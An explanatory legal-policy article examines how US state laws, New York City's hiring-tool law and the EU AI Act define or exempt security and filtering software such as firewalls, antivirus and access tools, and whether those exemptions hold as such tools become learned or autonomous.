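# Why security and filtering software is exempted from AI rules, and whether the exemption holds

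## What security and filtering software does, and what AI rules ask of software

Firewalls, antivirus programs, spam filters and related tools protect computers and networks by letting some data through and blocking the rest. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decisions have often exempted this software. Some exemptions name the products and exclude them from the regulated technology. Others keep a system out of the class with the heaviest duties if its maker intends it only for cybersecurity. How much an exemption changes depends on what the software does and what the law would otherwise require of it.

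### The products

A firewall passes or blocks traffic between two networks, typically an office network and the internet. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with "differing security postures", which usually means the owner trusts one side less than the other.

Antivirus software works on the files and programs themselves. The *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms* (2020) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines it as software that monitors a computer or network for malware (harmful software) and prevents or contains it.

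An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a computer for signs of attack and raises an alert. In its classic form it does nothing more, and a human analyst decides how to respond. A signature-based system compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, while an anomaly-based system, as the US Department of Defense (DoD) describes it, looks for activity outside the normal pattern.

A spam filter sends incoming mail to the inbox or the junk folder, or refuses it. A robocall filter, run by the phone company or an app, checks the calling number and its recent activity, then blocks the call or labels it as probable spam.

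Identity and access management tools control who may log in and what they may open. One common component is the AAA (authentication, authorization and accounting) server, which TechTarget's *Security management* glossary describes as a program that handles users' requests for access to computer resources. Authentication checks that users are who they claim to be, authorization determines what they may open, and accounting records what they did. Access tools admit or block people, whereas firewalls and spam filters handle packets and messages.

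Vendors rarely sell these functions separately any more. The US Election Assistance Commission's glossary, *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017), already included the "endpoint protection platform", a package for desktops and laptops that combines antivirus, a personal firewall and intrusion detection. A statute can list "firewall" and "antivirus" separately when the customer has bought both under one licence, along with functions that aren't in the statute.

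### One attachment, three generations of product

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email with an attachment that looks like an invoice. Security products have handled such attachments in three ways, introduced roughly one after another.

The oldest method is the fixed signature. Analysts at the antivirus company examine a malicious file and record something that identifies it, such as a digital fingerprint computed from its contents or a distinctive string of bytes. The program on the clerk's computer checks the attachment against a list of these signatures and blocks it if it finds a match. Anyone can explain the result afterwards by pointing to the entry on the list. The weakness is that the program lets through any malicious file that nobody has catalogued.

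The next generation produces a learned score. The company collects many files that people or other tools have labelled harmful or harmless, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its output fits those labels. The result is a learned model, meaning software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned model that labels files, messages, traffic or users as harmful or harmless is a security classifier. It might give the clerk's attachment a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product might block everything above 0.9. The classifier can catch a file that no analyst has seen if the file resembles others that were harmful.

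It can also be wrong in both directions. If the attachment really is an invoice and the product blocks it, that is a false positive. If the attachment carries malware and the product lets it through, that is a false negative. Signatures produce both errors too, but with a score somebody has to choose the trade between them. Lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and the product stops more malware, and more invoices with it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool wrongly flags: if 10,000 harmless attachments arrive in a week and the product stops 20 of them, the rate is 0.2%. (The numbers are invented. Measured error rates need a discussion of their own.)

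In the newest generation of software, an agent then investigates and responds. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Given the score of 0.93, it might open the attachment on an isolated test machine and find that the file tries to contact an unfamiliar server. It might then search the mail logs for other recipients, check whether the clerk's computer has contacted that server, find that it has, and cut the computer off from the network. Different findings would have led it to take different steps. Autonomous response means blocking, isolating, disabling or patching something without a person's approval.

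Mistakes do more harm when the software moves from signatures and scores to an agent that can act. If a signature or a score wrongly flags a harmless invoice, a supplier waits for payment. If the agent wrongly disconnects the clerk's machine, the clerk cannot work until somebody reconnects it, and if that machine runs the payroll, other people wait for their pay.

A single product may contain all three, running signatures first because they take little computation and reserving the agent for doubtful cases. Learning and acting are separate features, though they tend to appear together. A programmer can write a fixed rule, with no learning involved, that isolates any computer on which a signature matches, and a learned score may only add a yellow banner to an email. Legislators have had to choose which of these features to regulate, and their choices differ.

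### Colorado and California: rules about decisions

US state laws of this kind center on decisions about people. The fullest recent example is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The law it replaced never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the new duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's regulations on the same subject. California attached its rules to an existing consumer privacy act, so many automated systems may fall outside its rules because the act does not cover the businesses using them.

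Both states use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT). In Colorado it means technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a classification, that helps make or guide a decision about an individual. Much software fits this definition, but the duties apply only to ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A consequential decision concerns a person's access, eligibility or terms in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

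If all of that is true, the developer must give its business customers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. The business using the technology (the deployer) must tell people about it beforehand. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has thirty days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the technology played. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

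The tool that stopped the invoice would probably have none of these duties even if the bill did not mention security. It may process personal data, since an email has a named sender, but it classifies a file, and nobody loses a job or a loan over the result. Colorado's legislators still explicitly excluded antivirus, firewalls and spam filtering from ADMT. The exclusion matters mainly in less ordinary cases, such as when an employer dismisses the clerk because of an alert.

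### The EU AI Act: a wide definition and a narrow class

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 first defines "AI system" broadly, then sorts these systems by risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels on its overview page. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for certain others such as chatbots, and adds no rules for minimal-risk systems. The Commission's two examples of minimal risk are AI-enabled video games and spam filters.

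According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is a safety component of a product regulated under product safety law, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

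For a system inside the class, the main duties of the provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) are these:

- **Risk management:** assess the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them.
- **Data quality:** train, validate and test any learned model on data that meets set criteria.
- **Logging and documentation:** keep records that make results traceable, and give authorities and deployers the information they need.
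- **Human oversight:** build the system so that people can supervise it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it.

Providers must also put the system through a conformity assessment and register it in an EU database. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page summarises the duties of deployers, who must, for example, assign a competent person to oversee the system and inform employees before using it at work.

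The duty on accuracy and robustness is the one most relevant to security products. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider of a high-risk system must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also take measures against data poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data, and against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the model. Attackers have a motive to do both to a malware detector. But the Act does not require the vendor of a detector outside the high-risk class to declare its accuracy or take these measures.

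### Which of the three generations is an AI system

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out two questions to be answered in order: whether the product is an AI system and, if so, what purpose the provider intends it for.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the legal definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based; it operates with some autonomy; it may adapt after deployment; it has explicit or implicit objectives; it infers from its input how to generate outputs; those outputs include predictions, content, recommendations or decisions; and they can influence physical or virtual environments. Most of these elements do little to distinguish AI from other security software. Nearly all security software runs on a machine, has an objective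 and affects a virtual environment. The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet, because a system only has to produce an output that no human has controlled by hand or specified exactly. Adaptiveness is optional, because the definition uses the word "may", so a malware model that stops learning on release can still be an AI system.

That leaves inference, which the European Commission calls "a key, indispensable condition". The Act's preamble contrasts inference with software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The signature list is software of that kind, because analysts wrote the entries and the program compares and blocks, while the learned score depends on inference. The guidelines' example of machine learning is a similar product, an email spam detector that learns from messages people have labelled "spam" or "not spam" and then classifies new ones. The guidelines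 also list anomaly detection among the techniques for learning from unlabelled data, so an intrusion detection system that has learned what normal traffic looks like would normally qualify too.

Some products fall between the two. A product built on handwritten rules can still count as AI, because the Commission's list of AI techniques includes expert systems, which reach conclusions by chaining together encoded facts and rules. An intrusion detection engine that reasons over hundreds of analysts' rules might therefore qualify, although a bare blocklist does not. The guidelines also exclude software whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. An alarm that sounds whenever traffic exceeds last week's average by a fixed margin is probably excluded too. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission warns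 against applying the definition mechanically.

An agent built on a learned model is an AI system for the same reason as the software that produces the score, but their outputs can fall into different categories under the guidelines. The score of 0.93 is a prediction. "Isolate this computer" is a recommendation when shown to an analyst for approval, and a decision when the software carries it out automatically. Moving from prediction to decision does not by itself make a product high-risk, because that class depends on intended purpose.

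The provider defines a system's purpose, within limits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases that purpose on the instructions, sales material and technical documentation taken together. If a vendor's marketing promotes high-risk uses, ruling them out in the terms of service does not help.

A signature list therefore normally falls outside the AI Act, while a learned detector normally falls under the Act but outside its high-risk class. The difference is small in daily practice. The Commission's 2025 guidelines state that the vast majority of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act, but this is a slight overstatement. Every AI system is subject to the bans on prohibited practices and to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy among the staff who operate it. The European Parliament and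 Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened that duty but kept it. A learned detector can also enter the high-risk class later, if a provider or customer gives it a new purpose. Colorado's bill, by contrast, excludes its listed products from the definition of ADMT.

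## How the exemptions are worded

US lawmakers have exempted security software in four ways. The simplest is a listed-tool exemption that names products and applies whatever they do. The second is a listed-tool exemption with a proviso, a condition that ends the exemption, usually when the tool makes or replaces an important decision about a person. The third, a purpose exemption, depends on what a system is for and need not name any product. The fourth and mildest keeps a system under the law but relaxes one duty, such as the duty to explain a decision.

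The lists themselves are much alike. Most of the difference in outcome comes from the proviso, and Colorado dropped its proviso in 2026.

### Lists with and without a proviso

California Government Code section 11546.45.5 lists exempt tools without attaching any conditions. The section requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. Its definition of an automated decision system exempts spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, and identity and access management tools. An agency's access tool therefore stays out of the inventory even if it wrongly locks someone out of a benefits account. The omission has little effect, because the section only requires the state to count and describe its systems. It would give the locked-out person no rights even if the tool were included.

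New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote. The law exempts a tool that neither supports nor replaces discretionary decisions and has no material effect on people, and it gives junk email filters, firewalls and antivirus software as examples. The more natural reading is that a firewall is exempt only while it fits that description, though the law could also be read as declaring all firewalls harmless.

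California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology exempt firewalls, anti-virus, anti-malware and spam filtering, provided that the tools do not replace human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An administrator who approves every block the software proposes without looking at anything else would not meet these requirements.

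California's exemption excludes almost nothing that the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) doesn't already exclude. Technology is ADMT only if it replaces human decision-making or comes close to doing so. A firewall that takes over decisions loses the exemption, so the exemption mainly applies to firewalls that leave decisions to people, which were never ADMT.

Colorado's 2024 act was circular in the same way. It aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk AI systems, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The act exempted anti-malware, anti-virus, firewalls, cybersecurity technology and other listed tools unless they met that same test, so the exemption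 covered only tools that were not high-risk in the first place.

Lists like these reassure vendors that the law is not aimed at ordinary firewalls. They settle few disputes, because the condition that would bring a tool under the law also removes its exemption. A list without such a condition can exempt a tool that the rest of the law would cover.

### Colorado's list after 2026

The Colorado General Assembly dropped the proviso in Senate Bill 26-189, which lists fourteen technologies that ADMT "does not include", among them anti-malware, anti-virus, firewalls, and spam and robocall filtering. Most of the others are basic computing and internet services, such as calculators, databases, networking and web hosting.

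The neighboring provisions suggest that legislators deliberately chose not to put conditions like theirs on anti-malware. The same list exempts spreadsheets only if they leave the analysis to a person and contain no learned model. A chatbot is exempt only if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A court would therefore probably conclude that a malware detector is exempt even if it is built on a learned model, which would disqualify a spreadsheet.

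The list's position in the act matters as much as its wording. The act's duties apply only to ADMT, and a listed tool, such as a firewall, is not ADMT, so its influence on a decision is legally irrelevant under the act. The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, applies the same reasoning to another exemption in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). It explains that tools used solely to summarize or route information are not ADMT, so their output cannot "materially influence" anything in the act's sense.

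If an employer dismisses the accounts clerk because antivirus software flagged the clerk's computer, the 2026 act does not require notice, an explanation or human review because of the software. Under the 2024 wording, the clerk could have argued that the alert was a substantial factor in the dismissal and that the exemption no longer applied. The clerk's only remaining argument is that the definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", but courts seldom use that phrase to override an express list.

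The 2026 act gives vendors of listed tools a broader and firmer exemption, but it also imposes fewer duties than before. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the act omits the earlier requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments, as well as the duty of reasonable care.

The change also came quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), records the bill's introduction on 1 May, thirteen days before the governor signed it. The page gives the day of signing as the effective date, but under the act's terms little more than the rulemaking powers took effect then, and the duties do not begin until January 2027.

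### Cybersecurity and fraud prevention as purposes

The Colorado General Assembly added a purpose exemption to the definition of a consequential decision, which excludes "activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity". The same clause also exempts system reliability, controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and spam and robocall filtering, which is already on the list. A separate clause exempts technologies used for fraud prevention, including identity verification, consumer identification and monitoring.

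These clauses cover tools that serve cybersecurity but are not among the fourteen listed technologies, such as intrusion detection and identity and access management.

Neither clause has a proviso, whereas the neighboring exemptions for low-stakes decisions, narrow procedural tasks and routine academic administration apply only if the activity has no material influence on the outcomes that the act protects. The cybersecurity clause also lacks the word "solely", which limits the EU's exemption for cybersecurity components and which Colorado's drafters used for summarizing tools. Read literally, the clause therefore still covers a monitoring product that a company uses both to catch intruders and to measure how hard its staff work, because the product is "used for cybersecurity".

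The hardest phrase to interpret is "relating to". Suppose an access-management tool gives an employee's account a high risk score and locks the account, and a manager later dismisses the employee because of the score. On a narrow reading, only the scoring and the lock are exempt, because they are security work. The dismissal is an employment decision, and the act applies if the score influenced it. On a broad reading, the dismissal is also exempt, because it relates to a technology used for cybersecurity.

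The wording permits both readings, but the narrow one makes better sense of the act. The broad one would let an employer escape the duties by collecting its evidence through a security tool, and would leave employees who work on monitored computers with little of the act's protection.

Even the narrow reading has the odd result that the employee's protection depends on which product raised the alert that led to the dismissal, which the employee may never learn. The act does not apply if the alert came from antivirus software, because antivirus software is not ADMT, but it does apply if the alert came from an access-management tool, because that tool is still ADMT and only its security activities are exempt.

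The fraud clause is also ambiguous. It covers "identity verification, consumer identification, monitoring, and reporting controls required under state or federal law". If "required" applies only to the reporting controls, every fraud-prevention identity check is exempt. If it applies to the whole list, a check is exempt only where the law requires it. A bank that must verify new customers would be exempt on both readings, but a landlord who buys identity-checking software by choice would be exempt only on the first.

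The 2026 act is looser on facial recognition than the 2024 list. The list covered anti-fraud technology only if it did not use facial recognition, but the act's fraud-prevention clause doesn't mention it. A similar restriction appears only in the act's clause on economic sanctions, which exempts facial recognition if its sole purpose is to confirm a person's identity.

### The limit on disclosure

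Another provision relaxes the duty to disclose or explain things to consumers, without exempting anything from the act. The duty does not apply to the extent that meeting it would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of a cybersecurity or fraud-prevention program "required by law". The provision also covers programs on money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions.

A lender's automated system might reject an application partly because of a fraud signal. If the rules cover the loan decision, the lender must still notify the applicant, keep records and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. It may withhold details of the signal if revealing them would help fraudsters. The words "to the extent" mean it must still explain the rest, such as how income or credit history affected the decision.

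This provision somewhat supports the narrow reading of the purpose exemption. If every decision that involved a security or fraud tool were already exempt, the legislature would have had little reason to protect security information in explanations of decisions. The support is limited because the provision would still be useful when an ordinary explanation happened to expose a security program.

The act requires a deployer that withholds a trade secret to tell the consumer that it has withheld something. The provision on security programs has no such requirement, so an applicant could receive an incomplete explanation without knowing that anything was left out.

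### The attorney general's rules and the lawsuit

The act requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and allows other clarifying rules. The attorney general filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. An interim draft followed on 6 October. The rules were still in draft at the hearing, where businesses and consumer groups disagreed about them. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other groups objected to conflicts with existing law and the tight timetable. EPIC, a privacy organization, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

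The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) does not clarify the listed tools. It defines terms as ordinary as "alert" and "complaint" but not "firewall", "anti-malware" or "cybersecurity". On the act's exemptions, it states only that the rules are subject to them. The department's published questions for commenters cover material influence, outside vendors and developers' documentation, but not the limits of the security exemptions.

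If a security tool is not exempt, it matters whether its output materially influences a decision. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two standards for judging this. Under one, an output materially influences a decision unless its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the other, it does so only if it was a substantial factor. An output is not a substantial factor if, for example, independent information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume material influence if the outcome was consistent with a score about a person and the decision-maker either reviewed the score or used it to screen the data. The business can rebut this presumption.

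Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the October draft adopted the "substantial factor" standard and kept the presumption. So the phrase from the 2024 proviso has returned, but only as a test for technology that the act already covers, and it does not bring a listed tool back under the act.

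Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is a fair point, though the draft lets a business rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Crenshaw also objects to giving consumers their scores, partly because someone could use a disclosed fraud score to work out how the model operates. This objection suggests that businesses are not sure the fraud-prevention clause exempts every use of a fraud score. If they were, they would have less reason to worry about disclosing one.

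The litigation concerns the earlier act. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed on 27 April 2026 to suspend enforcement after the AI company xAI sued, and the legislature passed the replacement act within weeks. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement remained suspended. Both are secondary accounts, and it is very unclear whether a suspension agreed before the new act existed would apply to it.

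The state appears to be preparing to enforce the act. Crenshaw notes that the October draft keeps the 1 January date, and that the department promises in its cover letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030 the office must generally give a business sixty days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. Individuals cannot sue under the act, so courts may rarely decide what "cybersecurity" means in it, and the attorney general's interpretation could be the only one that counts for some years.

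### One locked account under five texts

One example shows how much the texts differ. An employer's job portal uses a machine-learning model to score each login from the device, the location and the time of day. When the score is above a set limit, the software locks the account with no human involved. An applicant who is traveling with a new phone gets locked out the night before the deadline and misses it. In each row, the employer is of a kind the law covers, so in the Government Code row it is a California state agency.

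| Text | Does an exemption fit the login score? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Not by name, and the tool must also have no material effect on people | Probably outside the law, because the lock does not assess the candidate |
| California Government Code 11546.45.5 | Yes: identity and access management tools, no proviso | Exempt |
| California privacy regulations | Not by name, and the proviso would defeat the exemption anyway | Covered if the lockout counts as denial of a job opportunity |
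| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | Yes: cybersecurity technology, with a proviso | Covered if the lock was a substantial factor in denying access to the job |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Yes: cybersecurity and probably identity verification, no proviso | Exempt |

The two texts without a proviso settle the case quickly, regardless of how much the applicant lost. Under the California privacy regulations and the repealed Colorado act, the result depends on whether losing the chance to apply counts as a decision about employment. The employer would argue that it only stopped a suspicious login and made no decision about the applicant. New York's law probably would not cover the lock even without the exemption, because a lock does not rank or screen anyone on merit. That could change if the employer passed the login score to its recruiters as a sign that the candidate was untrustworthy.

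If California's privacy regulations apply, Zweifel-Keegan explains, an employer must notify applicants before using the technology. With some exceptions, it must also offer them either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Most employers would presumably choose the appeal, since letting applicants opt out of login security would be odd. Colorado's 2026 act gives applicants neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

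If the exemption failed, the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would require a business that relied on a risk score to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The business would also have to suspend the adverse outcome, "where possible", while a person reviewed it, which could take up to 45 days. For the job portal, that could mean reopening an account that an intruder may control. The words "where possible" would probably let the employer keep the account closed, but the draft doesn't say how they apply to security.

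The same question arises when banks close accounts, with more at stake. The August draft counts checking accounts as a financial service, and it gives "Bank ABC closed your checking account" as an example of how to tell a consumer what was decided. A bank that closes an account because of a fraud score has made the decision in that example, using a technology that the act appears to exempt. The draft's definitions do not settle which provision prevails.

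### Terms the texts leave undefined

None of the five texts defines a firewall. That caused little trouble when a firewall was a box that compared traffic with written rules. A current product may include an agent that reads logs, investigates users and disconnects machines by itself. "Firewall" could then mean the whole product or only the part that filters traffic.

The sensible way to apply Colorado's list of exemptions is to ask what each function of a product does. Several entries describe functions rather than products, such as "spam- and robocall-filtering" and "spell-checking". If the product's label determined the exemption, a vendor could exempt any function by shipping it with a firewall. The list also includes databases, data storage and networking, and nearly every automated hiring or lending system contains all three. If one listed component exempted the whole product, the act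 would cover almost nothing.

On that approach, an agent that blocks malicious traffic works as a firewall and is exempt, whatever method it uses to identify the traffic. An agent that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data does not do this, even if the same licence covers both. In Colorado, the vendor would then rely on the cybersecurity clause, which exempts activities, and the outcome would depend on the meaning of "relating to". In California, the vendor of a system for state agencies would argue that the ranking is part of identity and access management, another term the Government Code doesn't define.

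The texts also do not address autonomy. Colorado's list treats an anti-malware program that displays a warning the same as one that disables an account. The California privacy regulations come closest to making this distinction, because their proviso depends on whether a person is involved. But the only test is whether software has replaced a human decision. A firewall that drops millions of packets a day does not obviously meet it, since no person ever decided on those packets one at a time.

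## The reasons given for the exemptions

Legislators began listing exempt technologies to fix a drafting problem that had little to do with security. They wanted to regulate software that helps make decisions about people, but their early definitions also covered spreadsheets. Later drafters exempted ordinary computing, in which they included security tools.

### The spreadsheet problem

New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force to advise on the automated decision systems that city agencies use. The law defined these as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or assist in making them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reported that this arguably covered internet searches and spreadsheets. A clerk who adds figures with a spreadsheet formula might be using an automated decision system, and so might an agency with a sophisticated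 predictive model.

Some members wanted to keep the definition broad, because a narrower one could leave out systems that deserved review. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the law was meant for and make any recommendations unworkable. The members discussed alternatives for months without agreeing on one. They proposed criteria for deciding which systems to examine first, rather than a list of exempt products. The criteria included whether a system uses personal information, how easily someone can explain it, and how serious and lasting its effects are.

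Meredith Whittaker, a member of the task force and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that the broad definition was an obstacle. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she wrote that the members from outside government had repeatedly argued for a definition that could include spreadsheets, depending on how they were used. The AI Now Institute (2019) also called the public record of the process insufficient, so outsiders cannot easily check the official account of the disagreement.

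A lawsuit in Idaho supports Whittaker's point about spreadsheets. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) cites the case, in which officials had used a formula in an Excel spreadsheet to cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. A court found the cuts unconstitutional. An exemption for all spreadsheets would have covered the one used in Idaho.

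### Passive computing infrastructure

The same problem arose in Congress with the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill on automated decisions that affect consumers. *Lineage Entries*, a set of short histories of legal definitions by Winters, Cavello and Richardson, says that New York's approach partly inspired the bill. Industry groups opposed it as too broad.

The sponsors revised the bill in 2022. It still did not pass, but its new definition exempted "passive computing infrastructure", meaning "any intermediary technology that does not influence or determine the outcome of a decision". The bill's examples include web hosting, networking, data storage and cybersecurity.

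Cavello, a former adviser to the bill's sponsor, Senator Ron Wyden, says the exemption was hardly necessary. The definition already required a computation's result to serve as a basis for a decision, so it excluded web hosts and data stores that only carry information. Cavello describes the exemption as "an extra precaution", or a way to appease critics who said the definition covered everything.

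The bill therefore listed cybersecurity as an example of technology that does not influence decisions. On the most natural reading, the exemption covered a security tool only if it met that description, so a tool whose score led to a dismissal would not be passive infrastructure, whatever its maker called it. Colorado's 2026 list includes many similar examples but omits the test that justified them.

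Richardson, in an article from the same year, takes a stricter view of how to grant exemptions. Richardson accepts that lawmakers need exemptions, both to make enforcement clearer and to answer the complaint that a definition is too broad. But Richardson argues that policymakers should first examine how agencies use a system, as well as its history and effects, without relying on marketing material. Blanket exemptions give developers a reason to design products that fit the exempt category.

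Richardson then applies this approach to email spam filters and accounting software. A spam filter calculates the probability that a message is spam, so it meets most of the technical parts of Richardson's definition. Richardson would still exempt it because agencies do not use it to make decisions or policy, and it affects the public only when it fails. A faulty filter could block an important government email, but Richardson considers the link to public harm conjectural. Richardson would judge accounting software case by case because some packages inform layoffs, contracting and cuts to services, even though the software seems as mundane as a spam filter.

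This careful argument for exempting one security tool does not depend on the tool being simple. It applies only to government agencies, and an employer or a bank may use security software quite differently.

### How the wording spread

The documents show part of the path from the federal bill to the state rules. Cavello reports that several later texts referred to the 2022 definition, including the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and two 2023 Senate bills. A later version of the federal bill on govinfo, the US government's document site, repeats the exemption for passive computing infrastructure word for word.

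California's first draft definition of ADMT resembled the bill's. According to Covington's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), it covered "any system, software, or process" that uses computation to make a decision or help a person make one. A footnote in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) cites the White House *Blueprint* and Richardson's article among the works that informed the agency's definition. It does not cite the federal bill, so the documented link between the two definitions is the *Blueprint*.

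The California Privacy Protection Agency names no source for its list of exempt products. It explains only that these are "common computational programs" and that businesses may not use them to get around the rules. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency says it reworded that restriction to match the employment regulations of the California Civil Rights Council, another state body.

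The link to Colorado is inferred from the similarity between the two states' lists. Both include items as specific as spam filtering, robocall filtering and spell-checking, which suggests a common source. Colorado's 2024 act included its list before California formally proposed its own in November 2024, but California had circulated drafts before then. It is unclear who copied whom, or who replaced the general word "cybersecurity" with named products such as firewalls and antivirus.

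### Who wanted wider exemptions

California's consultation gives the fullest account of what each side wanted, though most of the argument was about the overall definition of automated decision-making technology. NetChoice (2025), a trade association, called the agency's proposed definition "catastrophically unsophisticated". At that point, it covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, as well as technology that replaced the person. The Future of Privacy Forum more mildly asked that exemptions for narrow, low-risk AI be tailored to avoid unintended effects on socially beneficial technology.

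In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its definition of automated decisionmaking technology by dropping technology that only helps a person decide. The agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarizes, by number and without names, comments from people who wanted broader exemptions. One group asked the agency to delete the proviso that ends an exemption when a tool replaces a human decision, arguing that it left the exemption with no purpose. They said a company that based a decision solely on a calculator should be exempt, even if this was "perhaps not advisable". They also wanted the list of exempt tools to include other "low-risk, operationally essential technologies" and the search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates.

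The agency refused to remove the proviso, saying that without it a business could use a listed tool to make a significant decision and avoid the rules. Richardson reports that industry groups in the same dispute complained that the exceptions "were not fixed". They wanted to be able to tell from a product's name that it was exempt, but the agency wanted the exemption to depend on how the product was used.

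Another commenter objected that the definition could cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency answered that the rules apply to an agent if a business uses it as ADMT to make a significant decision about a consumer. The same would be true of an agent inside a security product.

The argument specific to security is that checking the law slows defenders down, while attackers use AI without asking permission. Lee makes this argument in *5 Steps to Build Safe Harbor for AI-Driven Cyber Defense*, published by the security training company SANS. Lee describes response teams that pulled analysts off live investigations to verify data-transfer agreements, and says that investigations of web domains went from taking hours to taking weeks once the public records of who owned them disappeared.

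These examples concern privacy and data-transfer law, so they don't show that a duty to explain a decision or offer an appeal would slow anyone down. Lee also asks for less than an unconditional exemption, namely narrow, auditable exceptions, supervised trials of defensive AI, and legal protection only for products that meet a certified standard.

The other security argument is for secrecy, which is part of Crenshaw's objection to disclosing fraud scores in Colorado. California's agency addressed this concern without exempting the tools. It let businesses leave certain security information out of their notices and explanations, but dropped a draft exception that would have let them refuse an opt-out on grounds of security, fraud prevention or safety.

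### Who objected

Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed a clarification that businesses must disclose the outcome of a significant decision, but called the overall reduction in scope "disappointing". Other commenters, as summarized by the California Privacy Protection Agency, argued that people tend to rely too heavily on automated output, so having a reviewer does not make a system safe. Some said that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to escape New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144. One group asked for reviewers to have enough time and resources as well as authority.

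The agency replied that its definition already requires a reviewer to analyze the output, which takes time and resources, and that a business cannot certify itself as exempt. This addresses the concern that a reviewer might approve everything unread, but not the concern that a reviewer might read each alert and still nearly always follow it.

These commenters' objection also applies to the proviso for listed tools, though they were not writing about firewalls. The agency narrowed the proviso when it narrowed the definition. For example, a manager might study an antivirus alert and other evidence, then dismiss an employee mainly because of the alert. The software stays exempt because it has not replaced the manager's decision. Under the agency's 2024 proposal, it could have lost the exemption because it was a key factor in the decision.

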